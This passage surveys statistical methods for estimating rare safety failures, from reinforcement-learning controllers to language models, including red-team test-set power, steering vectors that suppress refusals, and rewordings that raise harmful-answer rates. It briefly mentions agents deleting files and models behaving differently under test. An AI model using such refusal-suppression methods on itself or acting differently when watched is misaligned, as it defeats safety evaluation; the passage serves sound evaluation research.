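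The 50 scenarios also came from the pool used for training, so the rates describe driving in familiar conditions. Some of the improvement on Hard may come from cars that barely moved, and so rarely crashed, rather than from better driving. In 28.6% of the new method's episodes, the car had no cost but earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the standard method. Most of those episodes came from two of the ten training runs, which were enough to make the average look better.

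The test procedure can affect the results. An earlier evaluation reused one simulator for successive episodes, and the simulator kept some of its state, so each episode depended on the ones before it. In that evaluation, the catastrophe rate on Hard fell only from 28.3% to 26.7%. The final version removes this dependence by creating a new simulator for every episode. The earlier evaluation also used fewer runs, fewer episodes and random traffic, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

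### Ten thousand episodes without a violation

The driving policies failed often, but PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), had no violations on either of its two main tasks, with ten training runs per task and 1,000 test episodes per run. In both tasks, following the given path exactly would break the safety limit. In one, a simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while it follows a path that swings out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a quadrotor must stay below a 3-metre ceiling while it follows a loop that rises to 3.5 metres.

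For each task, the 10,000 clean episodes support three different 95% upper bounds:

- 0.03% for the average violation rate of these ten policies, from all 10,000 episodes together.
- 0.3% for the violation rate of any one of the ten, from its own 1,000 episodes. This bound also covers the worst of them, because if any policy had a higher rate, all ten would come through clean less than 5% of the time.
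- 26% for the share of training runs that produce a bad policy, from the ten runs.

The last bound assumes that the test would detect a bad policy. If a policy counts as bad when it commits a violation in as few as 0.1% of episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes can miss it, and the bound rises to 41%. The largest of these bounds is more than a thousand times the smallest, although both come from the same observation of zero violations.

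The researchers picked one saved version of each policy using separate tests of ten episodes, so the selection does not spoil the bounds.

The narrow range of start states limits the result more. All ten runs, and all the methods compared with PS2-RL, drew their start states from the same sampler. For the quadrotor, these lay within 10 centimetres of a single position along each axis. The simulated physics and the trained policies are deterministic, so each policy's episodes differed only in their start states. Ten thousand episodes without a violation are therefore good evidence about starts in this very small region, but no evidence about starts elsewhere.

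The sampler also accepted a start state only if PS2-RL's backup controller could bring the system to safety from there. About a third of states passed that test on a grid for the lane task that covered all permitted positions and headings at a range of speeds. It may be impossible to bring a vehicle to safety if it starts at high speed towards the edge of its lane, and the violation rate excludes such starts.

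### What a proof adds

PS2-RL has a mathematical proof of safety, which works roughly as follows. The researchers first construct a small region of states, such as steady driving in the middle of the lane, where a simple controller can provably keep the system. They then train a backup policy to steer into this region from as many other states as possible. The task policy, which does the lane-following or looping, proposes an action at every step. Before the system carries it out, a program simulates the backup policy from the current state and finds which actions would leave a safe route back to the region. If the proposed action would not, the program replaces it with the nearest one that would.

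If a safe route back exists at the start, and every permitted action preserves one, then one always exists and the system never enters an unsafe state. This proof doesn't depend on how the task policy was trained, so it holds for every seed, even for a badly trained network, and for every start state from which the backup works, including those the test never sampled. No number of clean runs can establish that. Even 299 would leave an upper bound of 1% on the share of bad runs, which the proof puts at zero.

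An ablation, which removes part of a system to see what that part does, supports this account. When the researchers removed the correcting program from a trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. When they added the program to a policy trained without it, all episodes were safe, but the quadrotor followed its path 41 to 45% less accurately.

The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are known and free of randomness and the program enforces its conditions exactly. In practice, the program checks the backup route at a finite number of points and solves for the nearest action to limited precision. Test episodes can expose a software mistake or a gap between the theory and its implementation, but they can't confirm the equations of motion, because the simulator uses the same equations as the proof. PS2-RL has not yet flown a real quadrotor, where wind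 and worn motors would violate the assumption about the equations of motion.

The other methods in the lane experiment show how differently seeds can behave under the same test. Each row of the table covers ten runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Violation rate over all episodes | Interquartile mean of the runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for each unsafe step | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
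| SAC-Lagrangian, a constrained method | 70.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| CPO | 35.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Large penalty for each unsafe step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CBF-RL, which filters actions with a safety function | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PS2-RL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO each produced at least one policy that broke the limits in every episode, even though both trained with a cost limit of zero. SAC-Lagrangian's results are consistent with seven such policies and three that were always safe. If so, ρ is 1, and its 10,000 test episodes give no more information about its violation rate than ten independent episodes would. A study that had trained SAC-Lagrangian only three times would have had about a 1 in 120 chance of getting the three safe policies out of these ten, and could then have reported no violations.

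At the other extreme, the violation rate of model predictive shielding varied little between runs. This method also simulates a recovery before each action, but it switches abruptly between the task policy and a recovery policy instead of correcting the action. Its worst run had a violation rate of 3.2% against an average of 2.2%, and chance would produce about this gap if all ten policies had the same rate. The violations seem to come from the switching, which every run shares, so a few runs with many episodes are enough to measure them. They also show that a method designed around a safety check can still fail in practice.

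The most instructive comparison with PS2-RL is the large-penalty method, which subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step and offers no guarantee. In the lane task, neither method had a violation in its 10,000 episodes, so all three statistical bounds are the same for both. On the quadrotor task, the penalty method had violations in about ten of its 10,000 episodes, the worst by 4 millimetres, and PS2-RL again had none.

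## Simulation experiments that search for rare failures

On the quadrotor task, the large-penalty policies had about ten violations in 10,000 episodes. A count of ten has a standard error of about three, so even if all ten policies were equally safe, the estimated rate of 0.1% would be uncertain by about 30%. In general, the relative error (the standard error divided by the rate) after n independent episodes is

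√[(1 − p) / (np)],

where p is the violation rate. A relative error of 10% takes about 100/p episodes, enough to produce 100 violations on average. That means 100,000 episodes for a rate of one in a thousand and 100 million for one in a million. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, consider a rate of one in a billion, which would take 100 billion episodes.

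Bounding the violation rate from episodes without violations takes fewer episodes, about 3/p, but this number grows just as fast as violations become rarer. In a simulator, researchers can use far fewer episodes because they control the random events and can make violations, usually called failures in this literature, happen more often.

### Importance sampling

Let x stand for all the random events in an episode, such as the hazard layout and gusts of wind, and let f(x) be their probability density under the stated test conditions. In importance sampling, researchers draw the events from a different density g(x), called the proposal, and estimate the violation rate as

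p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) I(x_i), where w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

I(x) is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The weight w corrects for the change of density, so if the proposal makes a layout 50 times as common as it should be, a crash on that layout counts as a fiftieth of a crash.

The expected value of each term is

∫ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × I(x) dx = ∫ f(x) I(x) dx = p,

because g cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that gives every possible violation some chance of occurring. A bad proposal doesn't change the expected value, but it can make single estimates extremely variable.

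The best proposal is f(x)I(x)/p, which draws only episodes with violations, in proportion to how likely they are. Every weight then equals p, so a single episode gives p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires knowing p and every way to fail, but practical methods try to approximate it.

Suppose 1% of layouts have a narrow gap, and a robot crashes in 10% of episodes on those layouts and never on others. Its overall crash rate is 0.1%, and estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 episodes with plain sampling. If researchers test only layouts with a gap and give each crash a weight of 0.01, they need about 900 episodes for the same relative error.

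### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, uses a score for how close each episode came to a failure, such as the smallest distance between a car and its neighbours. It does not need an explicit proposal distribution. The method sets a series of increasingly dangerous levels of this score. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains, the small failure probability is then the product of larger probabilities, each being the probability that an episode that has reached one level also reaches the next.

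To estimate a rate of one in a million, researchers could use six levels of danger with a probability of 0.1 each. They run N episodes and keep the most dangerous tenth. They then make N new episodes by slightly changing the random events in the ones they kept, discarding any change that takes an episode back below the level. They repeat this process until the last level, an actual crash.

If the N episodes at each level were independent, the relative variance of each factor would be (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N. Over six levels, these add up to about 54/N. A 10% relative error means a relative variance of 0.01, which requires N = 5,400 and about 32,000 episodes in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

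In practice the method needs more than this, because the new episodes at each level resemble the ones they came from. Its accuracy also depends on the score. If half of a car's crashes follow a series of near misses and the other half come from a steering fault with no warning, the levels will direct the simulation toward the first kind, and the estimate will probably be about half the true rate.

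### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to two kinds of agent trained by deep reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random initial pose. After about 275,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes.

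Choosing good test episodes required a predictor of the probability h(x) that the agent fails from a starting condition x. The final agent failed too rarely to provide training data, so the predictor was trained on records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often, with the stage of training as an extra input. This works if the weaker agents fail in similar situations to the final one. The predictor doesn't need to get the overall failure rate right, because only the relative risk of different starts affects how often each is chosen for testing.

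Because the rest of the episode is still random once the start is fixed, the variance of the estimate depends on ∫ f(x)² h(x)/g(x) dx, where f(x) is how often start x occurs under ordinary test conditions, h(x) is its risk of failure, and g(x) is how often the experiment tests it. The variance is smallest when g(x) is proportional to f(x)√h(x). Relative to how often it occurs, a start with a 1% risk of failure should therefore get a tenth as many tests as a start that always fails, not a hundredth. To sample this way, the program draws a start from the ordinary test conditions and runs the episode with probability √h(x). Otherwise it discards the start, which takes almost no computation.

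| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 times | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

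The speed-up for estimating the failure rate is much smaller, even though the estimate only had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. This is because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can keep returning to the most dangerous starts.

Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then repeated the short tests many times and counted how often the result was wrong by more than a factor of three. They take the good results as evidence that the predictor covered all the important failures, because missing one kind would have made the estimates vary wildly. That argument is sound here because they could compare the estimates with the plain episodes, but someone who used the method to avoid running 20 million episodes would not have that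 check.

They also used the predictor to choose the safest of 50 saved versions of a humanoid. Plain testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as safe as the one chosen by plain testing. The last version was not the safest, because the failure rate went up and down during training.

### Proposals that act throughout an episode

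The failure predictor controls only how an episode starts. Many failures come from a series of events, such as several gusts of wind in the same direction. Corso and colleagues treat choosing these events as a decision problem. An adversary observes the state at every step and picks the next disturbance, and reinforcement learning trains it to cause failures in proportion to how likely they are. An episode's weight is the product, over all steps, of each disturbance's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the adversary. The simulator's dynamics are the same in both cases, so they cancel.

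The test system was a pendulum that a simple rule-based controller must keep upright for 20 steps despite random pushes. It fell in about 2 of 100,000 episodes, so a test of 50,000 plain episodes contained one fall on average and often none. With two adversaries and the same number of episodes, the average estimate was 4% below the true rate, with a standard deviation of 12% over ten tests. The method failed in early trials with many kinds of disturbance at each step.

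*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) improved on this with a training procedure that makes the adversary cover more of the failure region. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the true rate, over ten tests of 50,000 episodes each, along with the spread between tests. The cross-entropy method is an older technique whose disturbances do not depend on the state.

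| System | True failure rate | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | Corso and colleagues' method, one adversary | Delecki and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 in 100,000 | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −41 ± 28 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 in 100,000 | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −26 ± 55 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 in 100,000 | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −91 ± 10 | −5 ± 27 |
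| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 in 100,000 | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | −91 ± 45 | +6 ± 10 |

The true rates are estimates from 10 million plain episodes, with an uncertainty of 4 to 7%, so the average errors in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. But most of these systems use hand-written rules, and a neural network may fail in stranger and more varied ways.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates of a similar size for a learned policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. Failures include falling, a hard knock to the body, getting stuck and running out of time. A risk model scores 10,000 possible terrain shapes at each step, and the test draws the dangerous ones more often. He and colleagues ran about 120,000 episodes per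 version and estimated 3.58 failures per 10,000 episodes for the original policy and 1.47 for an improved system that hands control to a specialist policy when the risk is high.

The same number of plain episodes would have contained about 43 failures of the original policy and 18 of the improved system. The weighted test contained at least 681 failures of the original policy, but its gain in precision is smaller than these counts suggest because the weights are unequal.

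A more serious concern is that the same risk model was used to guide the specialist's training, to determine when the specialist takes control, and to select the test episodes. A danger that the model fails to predict could therefore be missing from the training and rare in the test. The design limits this problem by using ordinary terrain whenever the model predicts no serious risk, but the reported uncertainty does not include errors in the risk model.

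The same paper includes an experiment with a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. Fifty weighted trials gave an estimated failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The effective sample size was only 12.4, because a few trials had large weights. The mixture He and colleagues used for data collection allows weights as high as 10, and one failure at that weight would add 20 percentage points to the estimate. The interval comes from resampling the 50 trials, so it can't account for a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of them.

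When each test takes a lot of computation, researchers can also get more out of each one. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) use the same tests to fit a fast statistical model of the system and to build the proposal distribution, while older methods use a separate set of tests for each.

### Missed kinds of failure

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. When Corso and colleagues used only one adversary, it tended to learn one direction, and the estimates were 51% too low with a standard deviation of 2% over ten tests. The cross-entropy method had the same problem on the pendulum. Estimates from plain sampling varied far more, but that variation at least made the uncertainty visible. On aircraft collision avoidance, the single adversary's estimates were 91% too low and also varied little.

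The robot from the earlier example shows how an unbiased method can do this. Suppose it also crashes in 0.1% of episodes on ordinary layouts, so its true crash rate is about 0.2%. The researchers don't know this, and their proposal draws an ordinary layout only once in 1,000 episodes, which still satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate. A test of 900 episodes then contains about one ordinary layout, and more than 99.9% of such tests include no crash on one. These tests give an estimate near 0.1%, about half the true rate, with a reported error of about 10%. In the remaining tests, roughly one in 1,100, a crash with a weight of 990 raises the estimate above 100%. These rare overestimates make the average over all possible tests correct.

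*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) mathematically analyses importance sampling with a poor proposal distribution. When the sample is too small to compensate for the poor proposal, the method in effect estimates the probability of only the part of the failure region it has reached. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the mismatch between the proposal and the true distribution of failures. Nobody can calculate that mismatch without already knowing the failures.

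Researchers commonly check the estimated standard error of an importance sampling estimate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this check is unreliable. For any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance is likely to fall below the tolerance, even if the estimate is still far from the truth.

Another common check is the effective sample size of the weights, (Σw)²/Σw². It ranges from 1, when one episode has all the weight, to n, when all weights are equal. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes it as an approximation to a better measure that cannot be computed. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalised Pareto curve, the same one used for extreme costs, to the largest weights, and the method gives a warning if their tail is too heavy. Both checks use only the weights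 that the test produced. In the example, about 41% of the 900-episode tests contain no ordinary layout, so all their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 900, the maximum.

The average weight over all episodes, with or without violations, is more informative because its expected value is 1. In those tests it is 0.01, which clearly shows that the test skipped 99% of the robot's conditions. But the average would also be 0.01 if the robot never crashed on ordinary layouts and the estimate were right. Even the ideal proposal fails this check, since all its weights equal p. The weights can show that a test neglected some conditions, but finding out whether those conditions are dangerous requires running episodes under them.

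Defensive sampling draws a fixed share of the episodes from the ordinary test conditions. If the share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method to estimate rare errors of language models. Defensive sampling prevents absurd estimates, but it finds a kind of failure that the search neglects no faster than plain sampling does. In the robot example, 450 of the 900 episodes would come from ordinary conditions, and the chance of seeing no crash on an ordinary layout would still be 64%. Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling did not help with the pendulum, probably because the ordinary episodes never contained a fall.

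Repeating the search from different starting points helps if researchers compare the failures as well as the estimates. The pendulum is symmetrical, so some of the ten single-adversary tests probably found only left falls and others only right falls. Their estimates would agree, but a plot of the falls would show that these tests each missed one direction. Comparing failures doesn't help if every search misses the same one.

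A separate test without importance sampling is the most reliable check, but it requires many episodes. If importance sampling gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the true rate is twice that, detecting the difference with 80% power takes nearly a million episodes.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, compute an upper bound on the failure rate instead of estimating it exactly. They train a classifier to mark a region that contains every failure, and use the estimated probability of that region as the bound. A poor classifier gives a bound that is too high but still valid. The guarantee needs a strong assumption, roughly that making the conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for some kinds of sensor noise but not for hazard layouts, where a large obstacle may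 be easier to avoid than a small one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives finite-sample error guarantees for certifying a set of safe starting states.

### Finding failures without estimating their rate

Developers often want to find failures so they can fix them, which doesn't require weights. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for crashes of a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate under the assumed noise.

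Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to find likely failures, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise patterns found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 episodes. These shares depend on how each method searches, so they do not measure the truck's failure rate. In preliminary runs with the same truck software, the adversary caused collisions in 3% of episodes at one learning rate and 96% at another. Warner and colleagues did not attempt to weight each collision by the probability of its noise, which they would have needed to do to estimate a failure rate.

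The adversary was quick, but its collisions mostly followed one pattern and needed very unlikely noise. The generative model found likelier and more varied collisions, but used about 20 times as much computation for each. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. A failure rate would not have given engineers this useful distinction.

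A single failure disproves a claim that a policy never fails, but not a claim that its failure rate is below 0.1%. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the situations in which the policy fails. Uesato and colleagues restarted their agents from every situation that had caused a failure during training. One humanoid passed all of these tests but still fell from other poses, because it had learned to handle those particular starts.

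### What efficient tests save when there are many training runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of test episodes needed, but not the number of training runs. Suppose the standard deviation of failure rates between runs equals their average. Even if researchers knew every policy's failure rate exactly, they would need 100 training runs to estimate the method's average rate with a relative error of 10%. They would also need 59 acceptable runs to claim that fewer than 5% of runs are bad.

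The failure rates of Uesato et al.'s five humanoid agents ranged from one in 180,000 episodes to one in 60,000, and those of their five driving agents ranged from one in 2,700 to one in 200. He et al. did not test how their results vary between training seeds, so their estimates of 3.58 and 1.47 failures per 10,000 episodes describe only two particular systems.

Efficient tests leave room for more training runs. Training a humanoid takes about 275,000 episodes and estimating its failure rate by plain sampling takes 510,000, so ten runs take 7.85 million. With the predictor, each estimate takes 15,000 episodes, so the same total is enough for 27 runs. If all the runs are acceptable, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is 26% with ten runs and about 11% with 27.

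This saving depends on the proposal working for every policy. A predictor built for one training run may miss a kind of failure that first appears in another, making that run look safer than it is. Uesato and colleagues' approach can reduce this risk with little extra work, because the early failures recorded in each training run can be used to train a new predictor for it.

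## Experiments on language models: from test sets to rare outputs

Tests of language models also consist of many trials of a finished system. In each trial, the tester sends the model a prompt and checks its answer, or gives a task to an agent built on the model and checks what it does. A violation might be an answer that helps with a harmful request, or an agent deleting files it should have left alone. A second language model, called a judge, usually decides which answers count as violations.

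Both the choice of prompts and the model's answers introduce chance into such a test. A language model normally draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 sampling configurations in total. Temperature controls how random the draws are. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed between configurations for 18% to 28% of the prompts. These seeds affect only the sampling of answers, so they correspond to the seeds of test episodes, not training runs.

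### More answers or more prompts

Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, just as episodes of the same policy do, so the formula for effective sample size applies again, with prompts in place of training runs. Suppose a tester samples five answers to each of 328 prompts, and half of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between prompts. The 1,640 answers are then equivalent to about 547 independent ones, and sampling more answers to the same prompts could not raise this number above 656.

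Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 with these numbers of prompts and answers, and reported that four prompts produced at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this result supports a rate per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not a rate per answer. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful answers, so the observed rate per answer could be anything from 0.24% to 1.22%.

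Sampling many answers to one prompt reveals failures that a single answer does not. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 plainly harmful requests to five models. They compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed with the single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
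|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved.

A precise estimate of how often one prompt produces harmful answers is weak evidence about other prompts, even very similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the most dangerous rewording of that question.

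### What a clean red-team test is worth

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, often with a fixed set of prompts. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, published an audit of eight such test sets in July 2026, containing between 250 and 2,100 items each. The audit's figures follow from the binomial formula, and recalculating them gives the same results.

AdvBench, one of the best-known test sets, has 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, and still a 12% chance on a set of 2,100 requests. The sets are large enough to detect common failures, since a model with a rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench.

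This calculation uses only the size of each set, so it overstates the evidence that some of them provide. The smallest set contains harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions. A clean result on either would be poor evidence about harmful answers.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harm is either p₁, which is unacceptable, or a lower rate p₀, which is acceptable. A clean test of n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by the likelihood ratio

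Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

A ratio near 1 means both kinds of model would probably have passed. In the table, p₀ is half of p₁ and the starting odds are even.

| Unacceptable rate | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Probability that the model is unacceptable, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

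Telling a rate from half that rate is hard, but the small test is weak even for an easier comparison. If the alternative were a model that never does harm, Λ for a rate of 0.1% would be 0.59, which is the probability that the unacceptable model passes.

In the second row, a single harmful answer among the 520 gives a ratio of 1.54, so it moves the odds more than a clean result does. In the first row, one harmful answer is evidence for the safer model, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five.

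How small Λ has to be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is initially as likely to be unacceptable as acceptable, a test with no violations must cut the odds that it is unacceptable by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

The formula assumes independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variations on one template. If AdvBench consisted of families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound would be roughly 1.9% instead of 0.57%.

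When an expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. One campaign can still be strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would for a rate of 0.1%. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Red teams usually report only how often their attacks succeed. To tell these cases apart, they would also need to try the same campaign on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable.

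These calculations apply only to the prompts in the test and others drawn in the same way. Kaur compared two of the sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. These prompts therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may represent deliberate attacks. The bounds also fail if a model behaves differently in tests than in use.

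### Six failures against one

Having too few failures is an even bigger problem when comparing two versions of a system. Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, tested whether language models give better help when given a description of the user's current state, such as focus or capacity. The researchers work for Area 2 AI, which developed this description. Human raters checked 360 answers from four models for safety failures. The models failed in 6 of 72 cases when they received the description with instructions on how to adapt to it, and in 1 of 72 when they received neither.

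The failure rate was six times as high, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The instructions may therefore have made the models considerably less safe or had no effect. Given one failure in the comparison group, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if the other group had at least eight failures, since seven give p = 0.063. If the observed rates are the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 150 cases per group, twice as many as the study had.

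Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the result a reason for further study and do not claim that the instructions cause harm. The result for the model with no failures in 90 cases warrants equal caution, because the upper end of its two-sided 95% interval is 4.0%, above the four models' combined failure rate of 3.6%.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may want to know how a model will behave over many more queries than it can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. In a single trial, the model may refuse both a query with a p of one in a thousand and a query with a p of one in a billion.

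The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure p for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction S of test queries that score at least as high, so that S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score there, −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the worst of n queries, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

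Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a roughly straight line, since the upper tails of many distributions have this shape. If the line is straight, the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10^(−6) and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67) for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000.

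Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers.

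Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% outside a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

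Because the forecast uses only ten points, it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. For a related quantity, the share of queries above a given p, averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the error, but a developer usually has only one set. With ten points, the slope has a standard error of at least 30%. In the example, changing the slope by 30% in either direction moves the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 0.5% or 4%.

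In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those containing a keyword from the instructions. Forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. All the experiments assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt breaks this assumption, and ten scores from older kinds of prompt contain no evidence about the new kind.

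### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The forecast needs a value of p for every test query, and estimating p by plain sampling is slow. Several groups published faster methods in 2026, most of which use importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the proposal distribution.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from this version and reweight the harmful ones to estimate the original model's rate. The unsafe version can also generate only the first part of an answer, with the original model generating the rest, which keeps the sampling weights from varying too much. The method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

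Some of the estimates are far smaller, down to 5 × 10^(−12), which is too small to check with 10,000 plain samples. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests also accurately predicted the worst of the remaining 70%. But if the random split separated individual rewordings, nearly every request in the second group had other versions in the first. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

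Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied rarer events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Their proposal is a copy of the model, trained until the event becomes common. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the training needs no examples of the event.

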